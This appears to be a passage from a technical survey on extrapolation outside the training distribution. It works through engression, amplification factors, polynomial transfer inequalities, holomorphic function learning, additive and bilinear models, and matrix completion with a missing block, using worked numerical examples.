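Suppose that X is a prescribed dose and that patients absorb slightly more or less than they are prescribed. If only the absorbed dose affects the outcome, patients who were prescribed 1 and absorbed 1.2 show what happens to a typical patient prescribed 1.2.

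The learner does not see how much each patient absorbed, but can infer it if g is strictly increasing. In the running example, let η be uniform between −0.25 and 0.25. The median response at x is g(x), so the learner can get g on [0, 1] from the medians. The 90th percentile of η is 0.2, so the 90th percentile of the responses at x = 0.5 is g(0.7), which is also the median response at x = 0.7. By matching these two values, the learner can infer that the 90th percentile of η is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The other percentiles of η follow in the same way. At x = 1, the 90th percentile of the responses is g(1.2), a value of g beyond the training support, and the highest responses give g up to 1.25.

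Shen and Meinshausen prove that, in general, the method recovers g up to the training boundary plus the largest possible noise. More noise therefore lets the learner extrapolate further, and with unbounded noise g is identified on the whole line. The theorem assumes that the model is correct, that g is strictly monotone and smooth, and that the noise is symmetric.

The median response is identified wherever g is, but other quantities are harder to identify. The mean response at 1.1, for example, depends on g up to 1.35, and the training data do not determine g that far. If g is increasing with slope at most 2, the possible means at 1.25 form an interval of width 0.125. An ordinary regression that fits the mean leaves an interval of width 0.5 under the same slope limit.

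The practical method, engression, trains a neural network that takes an input and a random number and produces a response. It minimises

mean |Y − Y₁| − ½ × mean |Y₁ − Y₂|

where Y₁ and Y₂ are two responses that the network generates at the same input. Without the second term, the best network would always produce the median. With it, the best network reproduces the whole distribution of responses.

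This way of extrapolating fails if the noise is added after g is applied. The 90th percentile at x = 1 is g(1) + 0.2, and the responses have the same spread around g(x) at every input. The data determine g on [0, 1] and the noise distribution, but any increasing continuation of g beyond 1 fits them equally well. The extrapolation uncertainty is therefore infinite unless the class of functions g is restrictive enough on its own.

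On such data, engression's noise-first model gives a definite but usually wrong answer. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic function with training inputs at only two points. One example is g(x) = x + x² with inputs at 0.5 and 1. In the noise-first model, responses spread out more where g is steeper, so equal spread at both inputs implies equal slope. The fit therefore approaches the straight line through the two medians, which gives 2.625 at x = 1.25, where the true value is 2.8125. The error is modest here, but it does not shrink with more data.

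If training inputs fill an interval, the data can refute the noise-first model. For example, a curved g with equal spread everywhere contradicts it. But the data cannot refute the assumption that the same model holds for inputs above 1. If prescriptions above 1 come as a different kind of tablet, the patients who absorbed 1.2 from a prescription of 1 may be a poor guide to patients prescribed more than 1.

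Shen and Meinshausen also compared methods on real data from fields such as climate science and public health. They trained on the part of each dataset below or above some value of the predictor and tested on the rest, in 590 configurations. Averaged over network settings, engression's squared error was at least 30% above the best method's in 14% of configurations, compared with 34% for linear regression and 60% for neural networks trained on squared error. They tested each pair of variables in both directions, and the noise-first model cannot be fully correct in both unless the relation is linear, so engression seems to tolerate some misspecification. But linear models often came second, and engression tends towards a straight line when noise enters after g, so part of its advantage may come from this tendency rather than from the noise.

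### Hidden causes that do not affect the label

Limits on the slope in each pixel are of little use for images, since a change of camera angle can alter every pixel without changing what the image shows. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead make assumptions about the hidden causes of an input. They write an image as x = G(c, s), where G is invertible, c determines the label, and s covers everything else, such as lighting or background. A new image may have a value of s outside the training range, but its value of c must have occurred in training. If the learner can recover c, a classifier trained on c also works for the new image.

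They give two sets of conditions for this. One allows s to change every pixel but requires c to take finitely many values. Let D be the smallest distance between images with the new image's value of c and images with any other value, measured at the edge of the training range of s. Let J limit how fast an image changes as c and s change. The new s may then lie outside its training range by at most

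D / (2J)

If D = 6 and J = 1.5, the limit is 2. A departure of that size moves an image by at most 3, so two images that start 6 apart, with different values of c, can at most meet halfway. The learner chooses the value of c that explains the new image with the smallest departure in s. For example, it could recognise a cat from a slightly unfamiliar angle, but perhaps not from behind.

The other set of conditions has no distance limit but requires s to affect only some of the pixels. The remaining pixels must determine c, and they must depend on one another strongly enough for the learner to group them together. A cow on the moon is still recognisable as a cow, but the conditions don't cover a 7 that has lost its top stroke, because what remains could be a 1.

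Kong and colleagues tested both cases on synthetic data with two classes, using 10,000 training points and a single unlabelled test point in each of 50 runs. When s affected every coordinate, their method classified 69% to 78% of the test points correctly, depending on the distance, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on the training data. When s affected only some coordinates, their method classified 70% to 76% correctly, compared with 52% to 56%. These are clear improvements, but well short of the exact recovery of c that the theorems guarantee under their conditions.

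Training data can provide evidence against some of these conditions, for instance if images of different classes are indistinguishable. But the distance argument also needs the limit J to hold between the training range and the new image, where there are no training images to check it. Training data also cannot refute the assumption that the new image's value of c has occurred before. For the lung scans of patients with COVID-19, the disease would be a new value of c, and no scan from before 2019 could have shown that the assumption would fail.

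## How small training errors grow outside the training support

Even when a function class allows every value outside the training support to be determined from the values on it, a learner with a finite and often noisy sample can at best find a function that is close to the true one on the support. Whether the two functions are also close outside the support depends on how fast small differences between them can grow.

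For a real-valued function g, let ‖g‖_P be its root mean square over training inputs, √(mean of g(x)² under P), and ‖g‖_Q the same quantity over test inputs. The *amplification factor* of a class H is

Amp(H) = max over g ≠ h in H of ‖g − h‖_Q / ‖g − h‖_P

If H contains the true function f, then every learned function h in H satisfies

‖h − f‖_Q ≤ Amp(H) × ‖h − f‖_P

The discrepancy bound adds a penalty that does not depend on the training error. The amplification factor instead multiplies the training error, so if the factor is finite, the test error goes to zero whenever the training error does.

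If two functions in H agree on the training support but differ on test inputs with positive probability, the factor is infinite, so a finite factor implies identification. The converse is false, since polynomials are identified by their values on [0, 1] but the class of all polynomials has an infinite factor. This is because ‖xⁿ‖_Q is exactly 1.25ⁿ times ‖xⁿ‖_P in the running example, which grows without limit as n increases. Two polynomials that differ by a small multiple of x⁵⁰ are about 70,000 times further apart on the test distribution than on the training distribution. For this class, a nonzero training error, however small, gives no bound on the test error.

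### Linear regression

For linear functions, the factor is easy to compute. Let h(x) = w·x, where x is a list of features, one of which may be the constant 1. The difference between two such functions has some coefficient vector v, and its mean square over training inputs is vᵀM_P v. Here M_P is the matrix of second moments, whose entry (i, j) is the mean of xᵢxⱼ under P. Therefore

Amp(H)² = max over v of (vᵀM_Q v) / (vᵀM_P v)

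which is the largest eigenvalue of M_P⁻¹M_Q.

For straight lines in the running example, this eigenvalue is 1.95, so a line with a root-mean-square training error of 0.01 has a test error of at most 0.014. For inputs beyond 1 only, the eigenvalue is 5.74 and the same line's error is at most 0.024.

The eigenvalue describes the worst direction for v. If the errors come only from independent label noise, least squares spreads them over all directions, and in large samples the expected squared test error is proportional to the trace of M_P⁻¹M_Q. The trace is 2.75 here and would be 2 without shift, so the learner needs about 1.4 times as many examples to reach the same expected error.

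Linear functions can also extrapolate badly. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r in training and no correlation in testing. The largest eigenvalue is then 1/(1 − r), which is 100 for r = 0.99 and 10,000 for r = 0.9999. At r = 1, the two features are always equal in training, so the training data no longer identify both coefficients and the factor becomes infinite. The data do identify both coefficients when r is below 1, but at r = 0.9999 this hardly helps the user.

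### Polynomials

To compare polynomials of different degrees, rescale the training interval [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. The test input 1.25 then becomes 1.5. The Chebyshev polynomial T_n has degree n and stays between −1 and 1 on the training interval. Of all polynomials of degree n with that property, it grows fastest outside. A standard identity, which *Fast and stable approximation of analytic functions from equispaced samples* (2021) uses in its proofs, gives its values:

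T_n((z + 1/z)/2) = (zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ)/2

At the point 1.5, z = 2.618, so each additional degree multiplies the value by about 2.6. The value is 61.5 at degree 5 and about 7,564 at degree 10, so a training error of 0.01 can grow to about 0.6 at degree 5 and 76 at degree 10.

Much depends on the distance. At 1.01 on the original scale, just beyond the boundary, T₁₀ is still below 4.

### A transfer inequality

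The definition of Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent assumes a relation between training and test error but does not identify which classes have one. In *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) derive such a relation for low-degree polynomials. It requires a *log-concave* distribution, one whose density has a concave logarithm. Examples include normal distributions and uniform distributions on intervals, boxes and other convex sets.

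Let Q be log-concave, let its support contain that of P, and let R be the largest value of p(x)/q(x). Then every polynomial g of degree d satisfies

(mean of |g| under Q) ≤ (2Cd)^d × R^d × (mean of |g| under P)

where C is a constant that does not depend on d, P, Q or the number of features. To bound the squared error of a polynomial fit of degree d, take g to be the squared difference between the fit and the true polynomial. This g has degree 2d, so the exponents double.

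R is the inverse of the usual density ratio. In the running example, the usual ratio is infinite, but R is only 1/0.8 = 1.25. A small R means that the training inputs are not concentrated in a small part of the test region. If they were uniform on [0, 0.01] instead of [0, 1], R would be 125. The power of R is unavoidable because the mean of x^d is exactly 1.25^d times as large under Q as under P.

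The proof rests on an inequality that Carbery and Wright published in 2001. It limits the probability that a polynomial is close to zero:

Q(|g(x)| ≤ t) ≤ Cd × (t / mean of |g| under Q)^(1/d)

P gives any set at most R times the probability that Q gives it. Choose t so that R times the right-hand side equals 1/2, which means

t = (mean of |g| under Q) / (2CdR)^d

At least half of the training probability then lies where |g| exceeds t, so the mean of |g| under P is at least t/2. Rearranging gives the transfer inequality, with C increased to absorb the factor of 2. The argument works because a polynomial that is large on average over the test distribution can be tiny only on a region too small to contain all the training inputs.

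### Disjoint supports and distant means

If Q does not cover P, the inequality needs a third distribution μ that is log-concave and covers both. The argument above bounds the mean of |g| under μ by its mean under P. The ordinary density ratio between Q and μ then bounds the mean under Q. The factor R^d becomes

(largest value of q/μ) × (largest value of p/μ)^d

and one may choose the μ that makes this smallest. For example, Kalavasis and colleagues take training inputs uniform on [0, 1] and test inputs uniform on [2, 3]. With μ uniform on [0, 3], both ratios are 3, and the factor is 3^(d+1).

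The choice of μ also helps with the two normal distributions whose means are 3 apart, where importance weighting needed 8,100 times as many examples. Kalavasis and colleagues construct a μ for which both ratios are at most 1 + 3/√(2π), or about 2.2. For the squared error of a straight line, d = 2 and the factor is 10.6, not counting the constant. The exact eigenvalue is 10.9. Knowing that the function is a line removes most of the difficulty, even though few training inputs come from the region where most test inputs fall.

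With many features, using Q as the cover can give a very loose bound. For 100 independent features, each distributed as in the running example, R is 1.25¹⁰⁰ and R² is about 2 × 10¹⁹, while the exact eigenvalue for linear functions is 21. A μ that is constant on the training cube and decays exponentially outside it reduces the factor to about 44,000.

### The constant that depends on the degree

The factor (2Cd)^d can matter far more than R. In the running example, the mean square of T₅ is 300 times larger on test inputs than on training inputs. The ratio part of the bound is only 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, so the constant must be at least 32. For T₁₀, the mean square is 2.4 million times larger and the ratio part is 87, so the constant must be at least about 28,000.

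The proven constant is much larger still. For the squared error of a degree-5 fit, it is (20C)¹⁰, which would be about 10¹³ even if C were 1. The inequality proves that transfer is possible and shows how the factor depends on P and Q, but it is too loose to certify a degree-5 fit.

### Missing labels instead of missing inputs

The constant is harmless when the degree is 2, as in truncated regression, where the learner sees an example only if its label falls in some set S. For example, a survey might record only incomes above a certain level. Let the label at input x be f(x) plus normal noise of variance 1, and suppose that at every input in the data, a label falls in S with probability at least α.

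The truncation removes only labels, so Kalavasis and colleagues apply their inequality to the label y. At a fixed input x, the squared error (y − h(x))² is a polynomial of degree 2 in y for any function h. The full distribution of y is normal and therefore log-concave, and the truncated density is at most 1/α times the full density. The mean squared error over all labels is therefore at most C/α² times the mean squared error over the recorded labels. When h is a polynomial, this factor does not depend on its degree.

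For example, suppose there is a single input and S contains only labels above the true mean, so α = 1/2. The average recorded label is too high by 0.80. Using it as the prediction gives a mean squared error of 0.36 on recorded labels and 1.64 on all labels, 4.5 times as much. More data would not reduce the bias. The guarantee limits how far the truncated error can understate the error on all labels, but it does not ensure that the learner finds the true mean. The advantage of this approach is that the learner does not need to know S, and Kalavasis and colleagues note that more sophisticated methods use such rough estimates as starting points.

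### Inputs that take only two values

The Carbery–Wright inequality excludes functions that are zero on a whole region without being zero everywhere. The difference between two threshold classifiers is such a function, and Kalavasis and colleagues use a threshold example to show that no general transfer inequality holds for classification. Neural networks with piecewise linear units can also be zero on a whole region, and in one of their experiments such a network failed to extrapolate where a polynomial succeeded.

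Polynomials lose this protection when every feature is either −1 or 1. Suppose every training input has x₁ = −1 and the test inputs are uniform over all combinations of feature values. The degree-1 polynomial x₁ + 1 is 0 on every training input but 2 on half of the test inputs. A learner therefore cannot distinguish it from the zero function using the training data, and the amplification factor of the linear functions is infinite.

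Kalavasis and colleagues restore a transfer inequality by limiting *influence*. Scale the error g, the difference between the learned and the true function, so that its variance under the uniform distribution is 1. The influence of a feature is then the average variance that remains in g when all the other features are fixed. In x₁ + 1, the first feature has influence 1. Let s be the share of all inputs that can occur in training, and τ the largest influence of any feature. If

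s ≥ c × d × τ^(1/(8d))

for a certain constant c, then the mean square of g over all inputs is at most d^O(d) × s^(−2d) times its mean square over training inputs. The reason is that a low-degree polynomial in which no single feature matters much has nearly the same distribution as if the features were normal variables, and for normal variables the Carbery–Wright inequality applies.

This condition is very demanding. With s = 1/2 and c = 1, it requires τ to be at most 1/256 for linear functions and about one in four billion for degree 2. It also concerns the error g, which depends on the unknown true function. Training data with x₁ = −1 do not reveal the coefficient of x₁, and the condition simply assumes that the error in this coefficient is small compared with errors in the other coefficients, which do show up in training. As the other errors shrink, this assumption becomes harder to satisfy.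 Kalavasis and colleagues prove that some gradient-trained networks meet the condition early in training but not later.

### Analytic functions of one variable

Few functions in applications are exactly polynomials, but many are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. An analytic function cannot follow one formula up to 1 and then switch to a different one, so its values on [0, 1] determine how it continues outside that interval.

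How far a polynomial fit can extrapolate a function depends on where the function stops being analytic in the complex plane. The usual measure is the *Bernstein ellipse* with parameter ρ, which has foci −1 and 1 and crosses the real line at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2. In the running example, 1/(2 − x) is infinite at x = 2 on the original scale, which becomes 3 after rescaling, so ρ = 5.83. On the training interval, the best polynomial of degree n has an error of order ρ⁻ⁿ. *Recovery of regular ridge functions on the ball* (2021) restates a theorem that allows extrapolation up to the edge of the ellipse, here x = 2 on the original scale.

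Raising the degree n brings the polynomial closer to the function but also amplifies noise more. At the test input 1.25, the approximation error is of order (2.618/5.83)ⁿ, while noise of size η can grow to η × 2.618ⁿ. The two are equal when 5.83ⁿ = 1/η, which gives an error of about η^0.45. For noise of one in a million, this means using degree 8, with an error of roughly 0.002.

*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) analyses this compromise for equally spaced training inputs with uniformly bounded noise. It gives an explicit degree for which the least-squares polynomial is asymptotically the best extrapolation. Once there are enough samples for that degree, further samples do not reduce the error.

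No method can avoid this loss, because functions that noise makes indistinguishable on the training interval can differ much more outside it. For example, the functions 0 and 10⁻⁶ × T₈ are both analytic and at most 1 in absolute value throughout the ellipse with ρ = 5.83. They differ by at most 10⁻⁶ on the training interval, so noise of that size can hide the difference, but they differ by 0.0011 at 1.25. Noise of 10⁻¹² can likewise hide the difference between 0 and 10⁻¹² × T₁₆, which is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.25. Reducing the noise by a factor of a million therefore reduces the hidden difference at 1.25 by a factor of only about 450.

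The ratio of extrapolation error to noise therefore grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Numerical analysts call such a problem *ill-conditioned*, and here the condition number is infinite. Trefethen published this result in 2020. Without an upper bound on the function in a larger region, the problem is even worse, because the true function could then include any multiple of any T_n.

### Many variables

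*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies extrapolation for functions of many or infinitely many variables. Training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] in every variable. Test inputs may have any distribution as long as variable i stays within [−ωᵢ, ωᵢ], where ωᵢ can exceed 1. The same guarantee applies even if all test inputs lie outside the training support.

Their "distribution shift constant" is an amplification factor that compares the largest difference in the test region with the root-mean-square difference in training. For polynomials of one variable and the test region of the running example, it is 2.8 at degree 1, 119 at degree 5 and about 14,000 at degree 10. Writing A for this constant, they bound the largest error of a learned function h in the test region by

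(largest |f − g| in the test region) + A × ‖f − g‖_P + A × ‖f − h‖_P

for any g in the learner's class. The bound follows from comparing h with g and g with f. It allows for a true function f outside the class, provided that some g in the class is close to f on both training and test inputs.

The functions they study are *holomorphic*, which is the complex version of analytic. A sequence of numbers bᵢ and a budget ε define the class. Choose an ellipse for each variable, and let its reach be the distance by which it extends beyond 1. The function must be holomorphic, and at most 1 in absolute value, in every combination of ellipses for which

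Σ bᵢ × (reach in variable i) ≤ ε

A small bᵢ means that the function stays smooth far out in variable i.

The main theorem links this smoothness to the size of the test region. Let ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1), so that ζ(1.5) = 2.618, and choose p between 0 and 1. The theorem requires

Σ bᵢ × (ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε

and also that the products bᵢ × ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) decrease fast enough for the sum of their p-th powers to be finite. (If they do not decrease steadily, the sum uses the largest product from each position onwards.) With m training examples and no noise, the largest test error is then of order m^(1 − 1/p), up to logarithms, with high probability.

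Suppose every ωᵢ is 1.5. An error of order 1/m (p = 1/2) requires the bᵢ to add up to less than 0.059ε. An error of order 1/√m only requires a sum below 0.17ε. If the sum is 0.62ε or more, the theorem gives no rate.

The proof controls amplification by assigning each polynomial term a weight, which bounds the square of the term's largest value in the test region after the term is scaled to have mean square 1 in training. If the weights in a class add up to at most k, the amplification factor is at most √k. With ωᵢ = 1.5, a linear term in one variable has a weight of about 21, while a term of degree 5 has a weight of 166,000. A class with k = 1,000 can therefore include linear terms in 48 different variables but not even one term of degree 5. Sufficiently smooth functions of many variables need mostly terms with small weights.

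### The "blessing of high dimensionality"

Adcock and colleagues compare the convergence rates of ordinary learning and extrapolation. In one variable, the error of ordinary learning for a holomorphic function shrinks exponentially in the degree, but keeping the amplification factor moderate outside the training interval slows this to a power law. In infinitely many variables, ordinary learning already follows a power law, and extrapolation has the same exponent if all the ωᵢ are equal and small enough. That exponent is the best possible for such regions.

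Extrapolation is less harmful here relative to ordinary learning, partly because ordinary learning is slower, so this does not mean that more variables reduce the test error. The constant in front of the rate also depends on the test region and can be large.

The test region can widen without limit in later variables if the function is smooth enough in them. For example, let bᵢ be proportional to i⁻³ and ωᵢ = √i, so that the hundredth variable ranges over [−10, 10] at test time. If the constant of proportionality is small enough, the error can fall almost as fast as m^(−0.75), compared with almost m⁻² inside the training region.

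Even with this result, the one-variable problem remains ill-conditioned. If every label may be off by η, the theorem's best guarantee is an error of order η^(2/3) for p = 1/2 and √η for p = 2/3. In both cases, the ratio of this error to η grows without limit as η shrinks. The theorem's noise term is the square root of the sum of squared label errors, divided by a power of log m, so it grows with m when η is fixed. For p = 1/2 and η = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee is best at around m = 10,000 examples, ignoring logarithms.

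The learner must know the size of the test region but not the bᵢ. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomial method is generally impractical to compute, and that their neural-network version uses specially constructed networks. Holomorphy is also a strong assumption about a region without training data.

### Experiments with functions and operators

Adcock and colleagues' experiments used more practical learners, which had no information about the test region. For a smooth function of 32 variables, the theorem predicted no convergence once the common ω exceeded 1.343, but the error of an adaptive polynomial method still fell as a power of m at ω = 1.6 and 1.8. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, although a result for one well-behaved function does not establish this for the whole class.

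The wing-weight function is a standard test formula that computes the weight of an aircraft wing from ten variables. After rescaling, the formula stops being holomorphic when the first variable reaches 7 or the fifth reaches 2.1. Adcock and colleagues trained an ordinary fully connected network on [−1, 1] in each variable, then widened the test region by a fixed fraction of the distance to these limits. For example, a fraction of one half extends the first variable to 4 and the fifth to 1.55. At every fraction they tried, the error fell as a power of m, but more slowly for larger regions.

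They report exact powers for two similar formulas. For an electrical circuit, the power dropped from 0.4 inside the training region to 0.19 at ω = 1.3, so halving the error there takes 38 times as many examples instead of about 6. For a piston, the power dropped from 0.44 to 0.21 at ω = 1.4.

The theory also covers *operators*, which turn one function into another. The variables xᵢ are then the coefficients of the input function in a fixed basis, divided by their typical size in training. Rougher test inputs have larger coefficients at high frequencies, which means larger ωᵢ for the later variables. If the operator is smooth enough in those variables, the theorem guarantees convergence on inputs much rougher than any in training.

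The main example uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. A Fourier neural operator, a network designed for such problems, learned to predict the rotation of a two-dimensional flow over time from its initial state. It was trained on smooth random initial states and tested on rougher ones. The error again fell as a power of m, but more slowly for rougher test states. In both this and the wing-weight experiment, the squared error was much smaller than the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Bounds that add it to the training error therefore greatly overestimate the test error in these experiments.

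The Navier–Stokes experiment is weaker evidence about inputs outside the training support. Both kinds of initial state come from normal distributions, which the theorem does not cover. On a finite grid, each distribution has positive density at every state, so q0 = 0 and the difficulty comes from an enormous density ratio. The wing-weight experiment does test inputs outside the support, using a formula known in advance to be smooth there.

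## Unseen combinations of values seen separately

In the wing-weight experiment, test inputs leave the training support because some variable leaves its training range. An input can also lie outside the support when each of its feature values appeared in training, but never all together. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) call this *combinatorial distribution shift* in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, give the example of a model trained to predict lightning storms on the US west coast and then used on the east coast. Both coasts have similar ranges of temperature and rainfall, but rain on the west coast falls mostly in the cold season, so warm wet days may be missing from the training data.

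### A table with one empty cell

Suppose a farm has measured its yield, in tonnes per hectare, under three of four possible treatments:

| | No irrigation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 2 | 5 |
| Fertiliser | 4 | ? |

Write f(i, j) for the yield in row i and column j. An *additive* function has the form f₁(i) + f₂(j). Fertiliser adds 2 tonnes without irrigation, so it must also add 2 tonnes with irrigation, and

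f(2, 2) = f(2, 1) + f(1, 2) − f(1, 1) = 4 + 5 − 2 = 7

In a multiplicative function, f₁(i) × f₂(j), fertiliser doubles the yield with or without irrigation, and the missing value is 10. Both functions fit the three observed cells perfectly. If the class allows any *interaction*, meaning that the effect of fertiliser can depend on irrigation in any way, those cells do not determine the missing value.

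Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative function into an additive one, so whether two factors interact depends on the scale used to measure the outcome.

### Additive functions

Dong and Ma study functions of the form f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k), where each fᵢ can be any function of its feature, however irregular. They bound τ, the square of the amplification factor. For two features with finitely many values,

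τ ≤ (2/λ₂) × (largest ratio of test to training probability for any single value)

λ₂ is defined using a graph with a point for each row and each column of the table. A line joins a row to a column if their combination occurs in training, and the line's weight is the training probability of that combination. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph. It is positive if and only if the graph is connected.

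Seeing every value in training is not enough to determine the results for unseen combinations, because the graph may be disconnected. Suppose the farm had data only for "neither treatment" and "both". Adding 1 to f₁(1) and subtracting 1 from f₂(1) leaves both observed cells unchanged but raises one unobserved cell by 1 and lowers the other by 1.

If the three observed cells in the table are equally common in training and all four cells are equally common in the test, then λ₂ is 1/2, the largest ratio is 1.5 and the bound is 6. The exact value of τ is 3. Errors of 0.01 in each of the observed cells can add up to an error of 0.03 in the fourth.

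In a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, 199 observed cells are enough to connect the graph, but their arrangement affects how much errors can add up. If they fill the first row and the first column, every other cell follows from three observed ones, as on the farm. If they form a staircase down the diagonal, the cell in the top right corner is an alternating sum of all 199, and an error of 0.01 in each can add up to 1.99. λ₂ is 0.01 in the first arrangement and about 0.00012 in the second.

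Dong and Ma also bound τ for numerical features. If every pair of features has a joint normal distribution, and each feature has the same distribution in training and test, then τ is at most k/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the training correlation matrix. For two features with correlation 0.9 in training, the bound is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The linear function x₁ − x₂ reaches this value as the test correlation approaches −1, so in the worst case arbitrary curves extrapolate no worse than straight lines. As with the earlier normal distributions, q0 = 0, so this theorem handles only an unbounded density ratio, whereas the theorem for finitely many values also covers combinations with zero training probability.

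A third version splits the features into two groups and allows any interaction within a group. It requires the joint distribution of each group to stay the same and all the features to be jointly normal. The proof does not extend to three groups.

For richer classes, Dong and Ma prove a negative result. Consider neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, w·x + b), and inputs of length 1. If a test input t is at least a distance δ from every training input, the single unit

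max(0, t·x − 1 + δ²/2)

is zero on all training inputs and positive near t. Multiplying it by a large number makes the difference near t as large as one likes. The amplification factor is therefore infinite whenever some test mass lies at a positive distance from the training support, even if every feature has a familiar value. This is a statement about the networks that exist in the class, and training need not find the bad ones.

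In their simulation, a network restricted to the additive form had a loss of 0.00100 on training-like inputs and 0.00118 on test inputs with different correlations. An unrestricted network had losses of 0.00105 and 0.01235, respectively. The true function was built to be additive, so the simulation shows how much the restriction helps when it is correct, but not how often it is correct.

Errors also depend on which feature shifts. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* studies sums of two functions, one for each feature, and finds that a learned predictor is more robust to a shift in the feature with the simpler function. Deep networks showed a similar pattern in image and imitation-learning tasks.

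### Turning a new value into a new combination

The running example has only one feature, and its test inputs include new values of that feature. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) convert this kind of problem into one about combinations. They write a test input x as a training input x′, called the anchor, plus the difference Δ = x − x′. For example, 1.1 becomes 0.55 + 0.55. The training data contain anchors near 0.55 and pairs of inputs about 0.55 apart, such as 0.2 and 0.75, but never that anchor together with that difference.

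The predictor has the form

h(x) = u(Δ) · v(x′)

where u and v each produce a list of p numbers. It is called *bilinear* because it is linear in each list when the other is held fixed. Two neural networks learn u and v from pairs of training inputs. For a test input, the method picks an anchor whose difference from the input resembles a difference seen in training.

The guarantee rests on three conditions. The first is coverage, which requires that the anchors and the differences can each be split into two groups so that the training data cover three of the four combinations. In the running example, values from 0 to 0.35 are small and values from 0.45 to 0.65 are large. If either the anchor or the difference is small, their sum never exceeds 1, so training inputs cover these three blocks. If both are large, their sum ranges from 0.9 to 1.3, which includes every test input beyond 1. The problem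 now has the same structure as the farm table, with blocks in place of cells.

The true function must also have the bilinear form, at test inputs as well as training inputs. Finally, the p numbers in its lists must vary independently enough within the small–small block. A quantity σ² measures this, as the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrices of the true u and v. If the squared training error is at most σ²/(4κ), then

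(test error) ≤ κ² × (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × (training error)

where κ limits the density ratios in the coverage condition and M is the largest absolute value of the true function.

A sine wave satisfies the second condition with p = 2, because sin(Δ + x′) = sin Δ cos x′ + cos Δ sin x′. For a sine wave of height 1 and the blocks above, κ is about 14 and the factor is at least 26,000. The bound implies that the test error goes to zero as the training error does, but it would rarely guarantee useful accuracy.

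The bilinear form is a strong assumption on the real line, because the only smooth functions that have it for all anchors and differences are polynomials, exponentials, sine waves, and sums and products of these. These functions are all analytic, so their values on [0, 1] identify them even without the theorem. The theorem adds a limit on how fast errors grow.

In one-dimensional experiments with training inputs between 20 and 40, the method extrapolated accurately to inputs from 10 to 50 for periodic functions. It did much worse on a polynomial, although a quadratic needs only p = 3. It also cannot extrapolate beyond the training range by more than the width of that range, because larger differences between inputs never occur in training.

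Netanyahu and colleagues then tested it on predicting where to grasp objects and on simulated robot tasks, with these average errors outside the training support:

| Task | Bilinear | Anchors with an ordinary network | Ordinary network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs, bottles and teapots | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object to a goal | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
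| Striking a ball of new mass | 0.149 | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.609 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand | 0.147 | 0.409 | 0.331 | 0.337 |

The method in the second column uses the same anchors and differences without the bilinear form, and it is often little better than the ordinary network, so the gain comes mainly from the bilinear form. In the pushing task, training goals were on one side of the table and test goals on the other, which is about as large a shift as the theory allows. The figures are averages over many network settings, so they favour a method that works without careful tuning.

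The method also needs inputs to be represented so that subtracting one from another is meaningful. For the grasping task, whose inputs are three-dimensional scans, Netanyahu and colleagues first compressed each scan into a short list of numbers.

### Completing a matrix

If both features have finitely many values, a bilinear function can be written as a matrix of *rank* at most p, in which each entry is the inner product of a vector of p numbers for its row and another for its column. Recovering missing entries from observed ones is called *matrix completion*. Much of its theory assumes that the missing entries are scattered at random, but here an entire block is missing.

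Simchowitz and colleagues analyse this case. Call the observed blocks A (top left), B (top right) and C (bottom left). If A has the same rank as the full matrix, the missing block is

C A⁺ B

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. In the farm table, this is 4 × 5/2 = 10, the multiplicative answer.

They point out that the bilinear form is not enough by itself, since otherwise a single entry would determine a whole matrix. If A, B and C are all zero, for example, any value in the fourth cell gives a matrix of rank at most 1. They require any direction in the row and column lists that matters for the missing block to appear in A, and to appear strongly. If A is 0.1 and B and C are both 1, the missing entry is 10, but measuring A as 0.11 gives 9.1 instead. The quantity σ² in Netanyahu and colleagues' bound controls this kind of error amplification.

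Additive functions have rank at most 2, so a learner that allows rank 2 can represent both answers for the farm. But every two-by-two matrix has rank at most 2, so this learner could put any number in the fourth cell. To determine the missing values, it would need a block A with at least two rows and two columns, so the larger class requires more of the combinations to occur in training.

Real data matrices are usually only approximately low-rank, with a long tail of weaker directions. Earlier results for missing blocks required an exactly low rank or a sharp drop in strength after the first few directions. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the strength of the i-th direction to fall as slowly as i^−(1+γ), for some γ > 0. When a learner fits a matrix of rank r, a larger r leaves out less of the true function but includes directions that A barely determines. For a learner that only fits the training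 labels, the part of their bound due to the omitted directions is of order r^(6−2γ), which shrinks as r grows only if γ exceeds 3. The result also assumes that the fitted lists are well conditioned.

The second procedure works for any positive γ. It fits a matrix of much higher rank, cuts the rank at a point where the strengths drop clearly, and then trains a smaller predictor to match the reduced one on block A while fitting the training labels. The corresponding part of the bound is of order r^(−2γ). With γ = 2, this part shrinks as r⁻⁴, while the bound for the simple learner grows as r². The procedure needs extra unlabelled combinations from block A.

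Kalai, Kanade and colleagues propose *partial matrix completion*, in which the learner fills in only the entries it can determine with high confidence. Their algorithm works for any sampling distribution and guarantees that the completed entries are accurate and have high coverage under that distribution. A block with no data may stay empty, because coverage is measured under the distribution that supplied the data.

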